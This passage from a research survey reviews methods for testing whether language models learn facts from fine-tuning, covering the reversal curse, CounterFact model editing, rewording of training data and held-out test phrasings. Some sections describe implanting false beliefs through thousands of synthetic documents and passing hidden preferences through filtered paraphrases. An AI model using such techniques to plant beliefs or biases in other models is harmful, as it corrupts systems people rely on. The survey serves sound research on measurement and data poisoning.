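### The right name against a random name

A model can score zero even if it has partly learned a fact. If training raised the probability of the right name from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the model would still almost never output it. The researchers therefore gave the model a description and compared the log-probability of the right name with that of another name chosen at random. This comparison keeps the question fixed and changes the answer, the reverse of the shuffled-question baseline.

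They compared the log-probabilities of the right name and a random one in 12 fine-tuned models, three at each of four sizes, and found no significant difference in any of them. In one run of the largest model, the average was −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for the random one, equivalent to probabilities of roughly 1 in 35,000 and 1 in 29,000.

The test isn't very sensitive, because each run compares only 30 pairs of names. Judging by the reported p-values, a single run could easily have missed a doubling of the right name's probability. The results rule out a large effect of training in the reverse direction, but not a small one.

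Oddly, the right name was less likely than the random one in 11 of the 12 runs, by about 40% on average. This may be chance, since all the runs share the same facts. But the random names came from the fine-tuning data, and some may have belonged to groups in which the model was trained to give the name after a description, which would have made those names more likely.

A later experiment makes this more plausible. Lampinen and Chaudhry repeated the test on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, with the right name and three wrong ones as options. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it always chose names it had been trained to produce as answers. So a random name is a fair comparison only if it had the same role in training as the right one, and the other 29 names in the same group would meet this condition.

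### Why the test on real celebrities is tentative

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4, without any fine-tuning, about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it named the child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son.

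The researchers call their conclusions from this test tentative because they don't know what was in the pretraining data. GPT-4 may get the reverse question right because its training data included a sentence that put the mother first, or get it wrong because it avoids questions about private individuals. To address the second possibility, they tested Llama models that had no chat training and found the same kind of gap.

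The choice of pairs also exaggerates the gap for GPT-4. The test includes only parents that GPT-4 had named, so its score in the forward direction is automatically 100%. Even if GPT-4 had been equally accurate in both directions before this selection, some of its reverse answers would have been wrong. The invented celebrities avoid all these problems, though their setting is less natural.

### Nonsense words

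The invented celebrities have ordinary names and ordinary jobs, which a model can still use to guess. Lampinen and Chaudhry used nonsense words instead. One of their datasets has statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the test is whether the model says that glon are less or more dangerous than femp.

A larger dataset takes a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects and replaces every noun, verb and adjective with a nonsense word. Dogs become "gruds", mammals become "abmes" and warm-blooded becomes "rony". The training data are 2,200 short articles. One kind of test question requires the model to combine two facts, such as concluding that gruds are rony because gruds are abmes and abmes are rony. The wrong options are true of something else in the dataset, so a model can't find the right one just by knowing which words tend to appear in such sentences.

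The researchers also gave their celebrity, comparison and two-statement reasoning tests to the pretrained model, which scored near chance. This check takes little work and covers two problems, because a higher score would mean either that the facts had leaked into pretraining or that the model could guess the answers from the options.

This control doesn't cover knowledge that becomes useful only after fine-tuning. The hierarchy comes from the real world, so a model that worked out that "gruds" means dogs could then use what it already knows about dogs. The test would then no longer measure only what the model learned from the training documents.

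Nonsense words can also make a task harder for reasons unrelated to learning. Gemini reversed the facts almost perfectly when the researchers put the whole celebrity dataset in the prompt, but its accuracy fell considerably when they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. They suggest that a model makes poorer use of a long prompt when it has no basis for predicting the words. The experiment did not involve fine-tuning, which may make strange words more familiar and so reduce the drop in accuracy. The researchers tried to limit the drop by using words of four or five letters made from plausible English sounds, which are less likely to split into odd tokens.

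For another task, they kept familiar symbols but invented the operation. Their "derivatoids" transform mathematical expressions by made-up rules that resemble differentiation. For example, $b^x$ becomes $x^b$. They designed the task partly in response to the hidden-function experiments, where fine-tuning may only attach a new name to an operation the model already knows. A model can't pass the derivatoid test that way, although it may still combine individual steps it already knows.

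### Real entities and fictional twins

An experimenter may be able to use invented facts about real subjects. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 models on made-up facts about real and fictional subjects to compare the two. They took real people, companies, plants and other subjects from short Wikipedia articles and created a fictional twin for each. For example, Gottfried Dienst, the Swiss referee of the 1966 World Cup final, has a twin called Gotthard Dietrich. The researchers then removed twins that conflicted with real-world facts.

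The made-up facts come in pairs that can't both be true, such as Dietrich having shown either 317 or 305 yellow cards in his career. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly five times out of five with the information in its prompt, so that a wrong answer would reflect a failure of learning.

Accuracy was about the same for real and fictional subjects. This suggests that a researcher can often keep a real subject and invent only the facts about it. But the real subjects were all fairly obscure, because the researchers chose short articles to avoid contradicting well-known facts. The result may not apply to subjects a model already knows a great deal about, such as Paris or Tom Cruise.

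The paired facts would also work well for training two matched models, one on 317 yellow cards and the other on 305. This would help because models are good at guessing plausible numbers. In one example, the correct number of campaign donors was 578, and the fine-tuned model output 912. Zhao and colleagues report that wrong numbers nearly always had the right order of magnitude. Giving credit for near misses would therefore partly reward knowledge from before fine-tuning.

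Accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of training data grew in proportion. Adding more invented facts makes the average score more precise, but it can make each fact harder to learn.

### What an invented name gives away

Gotthard Dietrich is invented, but his name suggests a man from a German-speaking country. A model could use the name to guess his sex or nationality, though it wouldn't help with a question about his yellow cards. If the names in a dataset suggested the right nationality for 80 people out of 100, a model could score 80% on nationality questions without learning anything from the documents.

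The researcher can measure this with the untrained-model baseline, or prevent it by assigning nationalities at random after choosing the names, so that Dietrich is as likely to come from Peru as from Switzerland. However, the model may learn some of the resulting combinations less readily because they are implausible given its pretraining.

The same problem could have affected the reversal experiment, because GPT-4 wrote each name together with its description. A name may therefore suit its own description better than a random name would, which would make the correct name more likely than a random one even without learning. It was not more likely, so hints in the names can't explain that result.

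Some invented names were already in use. Zhang, Li and Wu's experiments give Andoria the capital Copperton, but Andoria is also the home of an alien species in *Star Trek*. Other names become known after researchers publish them. Daphne Barrington now appears in other papers, including Lampinen and Chaudhry's, so a recent model may have read about her during pretraining, possibly in both orders. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored near chance on the celebrities before fine-tuning, but anyone who reuses the dataset on a newer model should repeat that check or generate new names.

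### CounterFact

When a model is fine-tuned on false facts about real things, recall from pretraining favors the true answer over the false one that the researcher is testing for. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a widely used collection of such false facts, to test model editing, which changes a few of a model's weights to replace one fact with another. Its questions can also test ordinary fine-tuning.

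Each of the 21,919 records takes a true fact and replaces the answer with another of the same type, such as one city with another. Record 1067 moves a Turkish university to Scotland:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Statement to change | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" |
| True answer | Ankara |
| False answer | Glasgow |
| Reworded prompts | "The headquarter of Gazi University is located in"; "Gazi University is headquartered in" |
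| Similar subjects, whose answer should remain Ankara | TRT Haber, TRT Avaz, AnadoluJet, Agricultural Bank (twice), National Intelligence Organization, MKE Ankaragücü, Turkish Red Crescent, Turkish Historical Society, Gençlerbirliği S.K. |
| Openings for longer text | "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by"; the same with "restaurants including"; "One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating" |

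The edit succeeds on the original and reworded prompts if the model gives "Glasgow" a higher probability than "Ankara". On the prompts about similar subjects, "Ankara" must remain more probable. Like the shuffled-question baseline, the prompts about similar subjects detect a model that has started to answer "Glasgow" to everything. They are also harder than questions about random subjects, because the model probably represents other institutions in Ankara similarly to Gazi University, and an imprecise edit is therefore more likely to affect them.

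The researchers tested several methods on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Their own method, ROME, changes one matrix in a middle layer so that the model's representation of the subject leads to the new answer.

| Method | Original wording | Reworded | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer on the false statement | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
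| The same, with a limit on how far each weight can move | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge Editor, a network trained on CounterFact to make edits | 99.9% | 95.8% | 6.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Knowledge Editor does about as well as ROME on the first two tests, but it also makes the false answer more likely than the true one for almost every similar subject (last column).

Before any editing, GPT-2 XL already gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of records, so pretraining does not always favor the truth, at least in a model this small. It also got only 78.1% of the similar subjects right. From that baseline, ROME lowered the score by less than 3 points and plain fine-tuning by nearly 38.

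### How scoring can reward old knowledge

CounterFact's comparison of two answers doesn't show what the model would generate. "Glasgow" can be more probable than "Ankara" while "Istanbul" is far more probable than both. Later studies often measured how many tokens of the right answer the model predicted, but usually with teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens at each step. If the right answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", a model that has been given "Massachusetts" can complete the rest from pretraining, whatever the question was.

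Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, asked Llama 3 8B 2,000 questions from an older dataset and used another AI model to judge whether Llama's own answers agreed with the dataset's. Only about a third did. With teacher forcing, Llama predicted 40.6% of the tokens correctly on the questions where the answers agreed and 37.6% on the rest, so the token score hardly distinguished questions Llama could answer from those it couldn't.

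An alternative is to let the model write its own answer. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) did this for six editing methods on three models, with an AI model judging the answers. On CounterFact, average success fell from 96.5% under the usual scoring to 55.7%, and for reworded prompts it fell from 40.5% to 28.3%. The drop varied greatly by method. On Llama 3 8B, a variant of ROME fell only from 99.9% to 87.7%, while another method, GRACE, fell from 100% to 0.8%.

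GRACE may still have taught the model something, despite that last drop. According to Yang and colleagues, its low score came mainly from models that gave the right answer and then continued with wrong information. This makes a model useless as a source of facts, but a researcher who wants to know whether it learned the fact could reasonably score only the first answer. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) also treats free generation as a core measure, because teacher forcing overestimates how well the model can produce an answer by itself.

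The questions about similar subjects have a different weakness, which is that they can miss changes in the model's predictions. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that changes many facts at once, and varied how strongly it protected other knowledge by a factor of 10,000. The score for similar subjects fell only from 89.7% with the strongest protection to 87.1% with the weakest, compared with 89.3% for the unedited model. But the share of prompts for which the model's most likely next token stayed the same fell from 95.4% to 74.1%.

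They conclude that the older score is too insensitive, and for a claim that an edit leaves everything else alone, it is. It is still suitable for checking whether a model has begun to answer "Glasgow" for every institution in Ankara. The newer measure doesn't answer that question, because it counts any change in the next token, including a harmless change of wording. (Researchers in this field mostly use older models, partly because newer ones may have seen the test data.)

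### How deeply a model holds a false fact

A model may repeat a false statement without using it anywhere else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 24 false facts, one at a time. For each fact, they used 40,000 AI-written documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat it as true. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and marked the false documents with a tag, because otherwise the model tended to bring up the false fact when answering unrelated questions.

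They chose facts of four kinds:

| Kind of false fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event the training data cover | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

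One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model about it directly, and also had it write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that it had been fine-tuned on something false, and had another model argue with it over four turns. The fine-tuned models mostly kept to the false facts in all these tests, except for the obviously false ones, which they often abandoned when challenged. AlphaEdit, a method that edits weights directly as ROME does, did poorly in all the tests.

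High scores on the most plausible facts are weak evidence of learning and need to be compared with the model's scores before fine-tuning. For events after the end of its training data, the model often agreed with the false version before any fine-tuning. The researchers had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the false version, in which nothing happened, was usually the better guess. The unedited model also refused about half of the direct questions about these events, compared with 20% for the fine-tuned model, and the reported scores exclude refusals.

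Slocum and colleagues also applied linear classifiers, trained to separate true statements from false ones, to the internal activations of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The classifiers picked out most of the implanted falsehoods, but none of the invented events dated after the training data ended and only two of the five dated before. The artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the classifiers may have relied on traces of that, so their results don't prove that the model disbelieved the statements they picked out.

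### Learning or resistance?

The researchers found that the untrained model's probability for a false answer predicted success after training well, explaining about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were a weaker predictor. Part of the relationship would appear even if models learned every fact equally well, since a plausible fact starts with a higher score, so it doesn't by itself show that models learn plausible facts more easily.

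Log-odds make this easier to see. Write $L$ for the logarithm of the odds of the trained answer against its main rival, so that

$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + s$$

where $s$ is the change produced by training. Suppose $s$ is 6 for two different facts. An invented fact might begin at even odds, with $L = 0$, and the model would then choose the trained answer 99.8% of the time. A false fact might begin at $L = -10$, about 22,000 to 1 against, and the model would choose it only 1.8% of the time. Training had the same effect on both, but the second fact looks like a complete failure.

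A low score on a false fact can reflect the model's resistance to the fact as well as a failure to learn it. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, so it had learned the law, but it could still identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text containing it.

Reporting $s$ next to the score would help, but $s$ doesn't measure learning alone either. Standard training updates the model more strongly on text to which it assigns low probability, so the same documents may have a larger effect on an implausible fact than on a plausible one. Matched arms would work better if they used two false facts that the model considers about equally unlikely. For example, one model could learn that cakes bake at 450°F and another that they bake at 250°F, so that both have to overcome the same knowledge of the true temperature.

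## Reworded training data and reworded questions

A model can't recall an invented fact from pretraining, but it may memorize a sentence that states the fact without learning the fact itself. If every training document reads "The capital of Andoria is Copperton", a model that completes this sentence may know only which word comes next. Researchers guard against this by writing each training fact in many wordings, so that only the fact stays constant. They also test with wordings held out of the fine-tuning data, so that the model can't answer correctly by copying, and ask questions that require the model to use the fact as well as state it.

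Rewording the training data, as with the five phrasings in the city documents, changes what the model learns. Experiments can also reword the questions, as in CounterFact, but this changes only what a reader can conclude from a score. Many experiments do both, which makes it hard to tell why a score rose.

### Fictional chatbots

Berglund and colleagues first trained GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of a single sentence about each of seven fictional chatbots. They then asked it 100 questions per chatbot, with the chatbot's name in the prompt, and found that it answered as that chatbot would at most 6% of the time. GPT-3 without this training scored 2%, and the researchers attribute the difference to errors in the automatic scoring of one task.

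The researchers then added 300 descriptions of each chatbot, which ChatGPT wrote in varied styles, so that "The Pangolin AI replies in German" might become "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". They also added three more chatbots, with 50 examples of each one's responses. The seven test chatbots still had only descriptions.

| Training data | Accuracy on the seven test chatbots |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 2% |
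| One description each, copied 300 times | at most 6% |
| Copied descriptions, plus examples from other chatbots | no better than the untrained model |
| 300 rewordings each | 17% |
| 300 rewordings each, plus examples from other chatbots | 37% |

The examples helped only when the descriptions varied, but rewording worked even without the examples. The researchers replaced copies with rewordings and kept the dataset the same size, so the gain didn't come from extra text. With the examples included, rewording 10% of the data was enough to beat the baseline.

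Scores varied widely between the tasks behind these averages. With both additions, GPT-3 always succeeded at imitating the chatbot that answers everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest", but never the one that answers in German. The first chatbot's description contains its answer word for word, so the model only has to recall a phrase. One perfect task out of seven adds 14 points to the average, so this chatbot could account for most of the 17% average from rewording alone. The chatbots that give antonyms (70%) and international calling codes (60%) are better evidence because their descriptions contain no antonyms or codes, but those scores come from the runs with examples.

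The score also depended heavily on the test prompt. The model scored 42% in the format of the training examples, and between 19% and 37% in four formats not used in training. When the researchers tried to raise accuracy by putting a worked example from another chatbot before two of these prompts, it fell to 8% and 5%. A researcher who used only those prompts might have concluded that the model learned almost nothing.

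The same experiment shows why a test should separate stating a fact from using it. The researchers used 50 held-out prompts to test whether the models could recall each chatbot's task. With enough data, even the smallest models recalled the tasks about as well as the largest, but they were much worse at acting on the descriptions.

### Biographies written from scratch

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what text GPT-3 was pretrained on, including how many similar sentences it contained. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating all the pretraining data themselves. They generated biographies of 100,000 invented people and trained small models on them from scratch. Each six-sentence biography gives the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the models on questions about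 half the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

| Biographies in pretraining | Right answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person, always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One per person, with the sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five wordings per person, always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording per person, in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings per person, shuffled | 96.6% |

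The model in the top row had memorised its biographies almost perfectly. Given the text so far, it predicted the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time. It still got most questions about them wrong, and no fine-tuning settings fixed this. More than half of its 9.7% accuracy came from birth dates, the only fact that always came straight after the person's name. It got 33% of those right.

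To explain this, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. In the single-biography model, a classifier identified the employer only 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared, when its accuracy jumped to 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from all the preceding text, including the birth date, university and major, and a question contains none of that text. In the model trained on five shuffled wordings, the classifiers could identify almost all six facts as soon as the model had read the person's name.

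This also suggests why shuffling helped more than rewording did. Five wordings in the same order all put the university before the employer, so the model could still use the university to predict the employer. Someone who asks a model to paraphrase training documents should therefore ask it to reorder the information too.

Varied biographies of some people also made the model better at answering questions about other people who had only one biography each. A researcher who rewords half the facts in a single training run and compares them with the rest will therefore underestimate the benefit of rewording. Comparing a run that includes reworded facts with a separate run that uses only the original wording avoids this problem.

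Including questions in pretraining can also provide the benefit. When the researchers mixed in questions about half the people, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person.

### When copies seem to work better

Training on reworded passages does not always work better than repeating the same passage. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted 120 passages about fictional subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, into the continued pretraining of OLMo models. They trained the model either on the same passage ten times, at intervals of 100 training steps, or on ten rewordings of it. They measured the probability the model assigned to the last phrase in a sentence copied from the passage, in a reworded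 version of that sentence, and in a new sentence that combined several statements.

Identical copies produced the larger immediate gain on all three tests, including the reworded one, but the model forgot them faster. For the 7-billion-parameter model midway through pretraining, the fitted rate of forgetting on copied sentences was 0.25 after identical copies and 0.21 after rewordings, and on sentences that combined statements it was 0.20 and 0.15. By step 2,000 the two conditions had reached a similar level. At the latest checkpoint the order was reversed for combined statements. The clearest benefit of rewording was that the model did almost as well on reworded sentences as on copied ones.

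These results differ less from the biography results than they appear to, because Chang and colleagues measured probabilities, which can rise a great deal before the model outputs the right answer, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted exact answers. Batch size, the amount of text used for each weight update, may also matter. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, found that rewording helps with small batches and that the benefit shrinks as batches grow.

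Lee and colleagues also question whether the number of wordings is the right thing to count. They trained OLMo 2 7B on recent scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports, keeping the amount of relevant text equal across conditions:

| Training text | Multiple choice, stated facts | Multiple choice, inferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
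| Originals and nine rewordings of each | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Blog posts, textbook chapters and forum answers about the documents | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Nine rewordings made almost no difference here, while texts that explained the material in a new way helped with both kinds of question. However, the model assigned lower probability to the documents' exact phrases after training on the explanatory texts than after training on the originals. The best training text therefore depends on how learning is measured.

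### Identical facts, different question forms

All these experiments change how the training data present the tested facts. When accuracy rises, the model may have learned the facts better, or it may have learned the same facts in a way that lets it recall them in response to more questions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated these explanations in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* by training two models in two stages.

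The experiment used Pythia-410M, a small open model, and 2,000 invented pairs of countries and capitals. In the first stage, one copy of the model saw 1,000 pairs only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other copy saw the same pairs in five forms: the statement, a label ("Capital of A: B."), a question with its answer, a dialogue and a command. In the second stage, both copies received the same training on the other 1,000 pairs, all written as statements.

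The researchers then tested 300 of the second-stage pairs with eight prompts. Only the first prompt in this table had appeared in training.

| Prompt | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
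| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

Both models recalled nearly every capital when the prompt matched the training sentence. When the prompt looked like an item in a list, with a dash and a colon, one model scored 0.0% and the other 97.7%. Both models went through the same second stage, so this difference must come from the first stage, which contained none of the tested facts. Someone who had tested the lower-scoring model only with the list form would have concluded that it had learned nothing.

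After four times as many updates on the new facts, the statement-only model still scored zero on the list form in every run.

The most direct evidence that this model had learned the capitals comes from an experiment on its activations. The researchers gave it the list prompt but replaced its activations just before the answer with those produced by "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. Activations from a prompt about a different country raised it almost as much, to 95.1%. These could not have carried the answer, so the capitals must already have been in the weights. Random activations of the same size had no effect.

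The first stage also didn't need to teach true facts. The model later scored 63.9% on the list form when the first stage paired each country with another country's capital, and 90.0% when it taught currencies instead of capitals.

The list form, however, was not entirely new to the five-form model, because it is the label form from the first stage with a dash in front. On the two prompts that shared no pair of consecutive tokens with any first-stage form, "X's capital is" and "X capital:", the model reached only 16.5% and 22.7%. It had learned to answer after certain familiar phrases but had not gained a general ability to answer reworded questions.

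Rewording statements is also a poor substitute for practice with questions. When the researchers wrote 5% of the second-stage facts in the five forms, the statement-only model scored 38.1% on the list form for facts it had seen only as statements. When they used reworded statements for that 5% instead, the model scored 0.3%.

Larger or more extensively trained models may not fail so badly. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.3% on the list form without the five-form training, although Llama 3.2 1B scored only 4.8%. A current chatbot has been trained on a huge number of questions in many forms, so it probably behaves more like the five-form model. But familiarity with a question form is a kind of pretraining knowledge, and inventing the facts doesn't control for it. If a base model and a chatbot learn the same invented facts equally well, the chatbot may still score higher because it has been trained more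 on answering questions.

### How the final words give the answer away

A researcher might look at the statement-only model's scores and see three successes on prompts it had supposedly never encountered. But all three of those prompts end with "of X is", just like the training sentence. To study this, Jang and colleagues wrote sixteen prompts in advance and grouped them by how many of the training sentence's final words came right before the answer:

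| Shared final words | Number of prompts | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0% | |
| "is" | 3 | 2% | 0.2–3.9% |
| "X is" | 4 | 42% | 8.5–89.1% |
| "of X is" | 4 | 59% | 18.7–94.8% |
| "capital of X is" | 4 | 97% | 89.5–99.5% |

A prompt in the bottom row, such as "So the capital of X is", hardly counts as a reworded question because it contains nearly the whole training sentence. But it would pass a check that only rules out identical prompts.

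The wide ranges in the middle rows show that the score depends on more than the final words. "The capital in X is" and "The chief city in X is" both end with the same two words as the training sentence, but the model scored 89.1% on the first and 8.5% on the second. Keeping the word "capital" accounted for most of the gap. The pattern didn't change when the researchers put an unrelated 30-token passage before the prompts.

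A little evidence suggests the same leak occurs in another method. *User as Engram* (2026) describes a way to store facts about a user as small edits to a model's weights. After the researchers stored four facts, each with one prompt, the model answered half of 20 rewordings correctly. The rewordings it answered correctly tended to end in the same tokens as the original prompt.

The choice of test wordings can therefore determine the result. Depending on which three of Jang and colleagues' sixteen prompts are used, the same model's average score on the same facts could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. Reporting the score for each wording and stating how the wordings were chosen both make this dependence visible.

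### Splitting the wordings

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught OLMo 2 1B new facts about invented people and little-known products. They wrote 15 phrasings of each fact, used 12 for training and kept 3 for the test. Training on 12 phrasings gives the model plenty of variety, and testing on three makes the result less dependent on any one phrasing, though three is still few.

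For a smaller model trained from scratch, they split 25 phrasings separately for each person and attribute, using 20 for training and 5 for the test. If the splits are random, each phrasing appears in training for about 400 of the 500 new people. The model has therefore been trained on each test phrasing, but never in combination with that person's fact. This largely prevents the failure in Jang and colleagues' experiment, where the model had learned the fact but not how to answer that form of question.

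The alternative is to keep a phrasing out of the training data for every fact. This is a stricter test, but it combines learning the fact with coping with a new question form. A researcher can include both kinds of held-out phrasing, along with a phrasing from the training data as a check:

| Phrasing used in training for this fact | Phrasing used only for other facts | Phrasing never used in training | Most likely explanation |
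|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The model didn't learn the fact, or can't currently reach it |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | It learned the fact only as part of a particular sentence |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | It learned the fact but can't retrieve it from a new question form |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | It learned the fact and can retrieve it flexibly |

Even the top row doesn't prove that the fact is absent from the weights. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 on facts about invented people. Its recall of older facts collapsed, then partly recovered as the same training continued. The older facts never reappeared in the training data, so the model must have kept them during the collapse.

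Each held-out phrasing also needs a check for shared endings, as explained above, and for answers that appear in the question. Asking who makes the BMW X5, for instance, tests copying more than recall. Palit and colleagues removed facts whose answer appeared in the prompt, which left 422 of the 1,106 older facts.

### Questions that require using the fact

Held-out wordings still ask the model to state the fact. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, went further by testing each invented fact with five types of question. One fact was that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C:

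| Type | What the question asks | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How Zorvathine changes phase | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C | It melts |
| Application | How to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | How it responds to cooling, unlike an ordinary metal | It would melt |

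The researchers graded every answer in two ways. Strict grading required the right conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that stated the fact without answering the question. If the model replied to the liquid nitrogen question by saying only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, it passed the lenient grading and failed the strict one. The gap between the two scores measures how often the model can state a fact but not use it. (The gap would also shrink if the model simply recalled less, so the researchers treat strict accuracy as their main measure.)

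The Qwen3 models had a gap of 26 to 28 percentage points after training on the same statement in two fixed formats, but only 3 to 4 points after training on 24 varied examples of each fact.

The varied examples included consequences of the fact and contrasts with common knowledge, so the model may have practised the kinds of answer the test required. To check this, the researchers trained it on 24 prompts that asked only for recall or paraphrase. The gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Longer training on the repeated statement did not consistently improve performance on the harder questions. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking for the fact in varied ways, even without worked applications.

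This seems to conflict with the result of Zhang, Li and Wu, whose models answered every direct question about invented capitals and animals but struggled to use the facts. Although Zhang and colleagues wrote each fact in ten wordings, Llama 3 8B scored only 58.2% when choosing the right answer from a list. One possible reason is that their wordings were all statements, while O'Neill and colleagues' examples included questions. The two experiments also used different models and tests, so a direct comparison is needed to test this explanation.

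O'Neill and colleagues also measured the floor and ceiling of their test. Under lenient grading, the untrained model scored 4%, so guessing was rarely enough. It scored 91% when the researchers put the fact in its prompt, so even a model with perfect access to the fact would be expected to fail about 9% of the time. Without the second score, readers could easily blame the training for failures caused by confusing or overly difficult questions.

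A model that fails all five types of question about a fact may still retain some of what it learned. The researchers taught a model twenty facts in sequence, then looked at 54 cases in which it could no longer answer any question about an earlier fact. In the median case, a plain statement of the fact kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training.

### What a paraphrasing model can add

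Writing hundreds of wordings by hand is slow, so researchers usually have another model do it. For *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, a 2026 study, GPT-5.5-mini wrote 200 to 300 short documents about each invented entity in each language. A model that rewords a sentence can add information that the original didn't contain.

In the chatbot experiment, ChatGPT's rewordings sometimes added details. The researchers checked by hand that none of them showed a chatbot performing its task. If one had quoted Pangolin saying "Es ist sonnig", the training data would have contained an example of the behavior that the model was supposed to infer from a description.

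When rewording facts about the real world, the paraphrasing model can also introduce its own pretraining knowledge. If asked to reword the false claim that Gazi University is in Glasgow, it might quietly change the city to Ankara or mention that the university is Turkish. The fine-tuned model would then be trained on contradictory evidence, and a low score would be a poor measure of its ability to learn false facts.

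A good safeguard is to hide the fact from the paraphrasing model. The researcher can ask for rewordings of "The headquarters of [organization] is in [city]" and fill in the names afterwards. This also lets matched training arms use sentences that differ only in the answer. But every fact then appears in the same set of sentences, which are likely to be less varied than documents written separately for each fact.

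Test questions can leak in a similar way. The cross-lingual study generated its questions separately from the training documents and kept them out of the training data, but related models can still produce the same phrases. Lee and colleagues therefore counted how often each test question's target phrase appeared in each type of training text. These phrases were less common in the explanatory texts than in the original documents or the rewordings, so repeated phrases can't explain why the explanatory texts worked better.

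However, counting phrases can't detect an answer that is worded differently. When a model writes a textbook chapter about a paper, it may draw a conclusion that is also the answer to an inference question. The trained model would then only need to recall that conclusion. This could explain part of the rise in inference scores from 41.7% to 50.9%. To rule it out, a person or another model would have to check the training texts for each conclusion.

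A paraphrase can also carry a preference of the model that wrote it, without any reader noticing. Gisler and He (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, instructed a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. A second model trained on these paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal, even though the researchers had strictly filtered out unfaithful paraphrases. The preference transferred even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) used a stricter filter and reports the same kind of transfer in Llama 3.1 8B for a preference for tigers.

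These experiments concern preferences, and acquiring a preference for tigers won't help a model name the capital of an invented country. The risk is greater for tests where a general liking for an answer could raise the score, such as asking the model to name its favorite city. If different models, or the same model with different instructions, paraphrase the data for two training arms, the arms may differ in more than the fact under test. Using one paraphrasing model with the same instructions for both arms makes this less likely, and using placeholders reduces the risk further because both arms get the same text.

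## Two-step questions with real, invented and mixed facts

The food questions in the hidden-city experiment required a model to connect two facts, one linking City 50337 to France and the other linking France to a French dish. Other researchers study this kind of connection by itself, with questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" To reason its way to the answer, a model has to go from the song to John Lennon, then to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge, an intermediate answer that the question never names. The model has to reply immediately, because a chain of thought would let it write "John Lennon" first and so answer two easier questions in turn.

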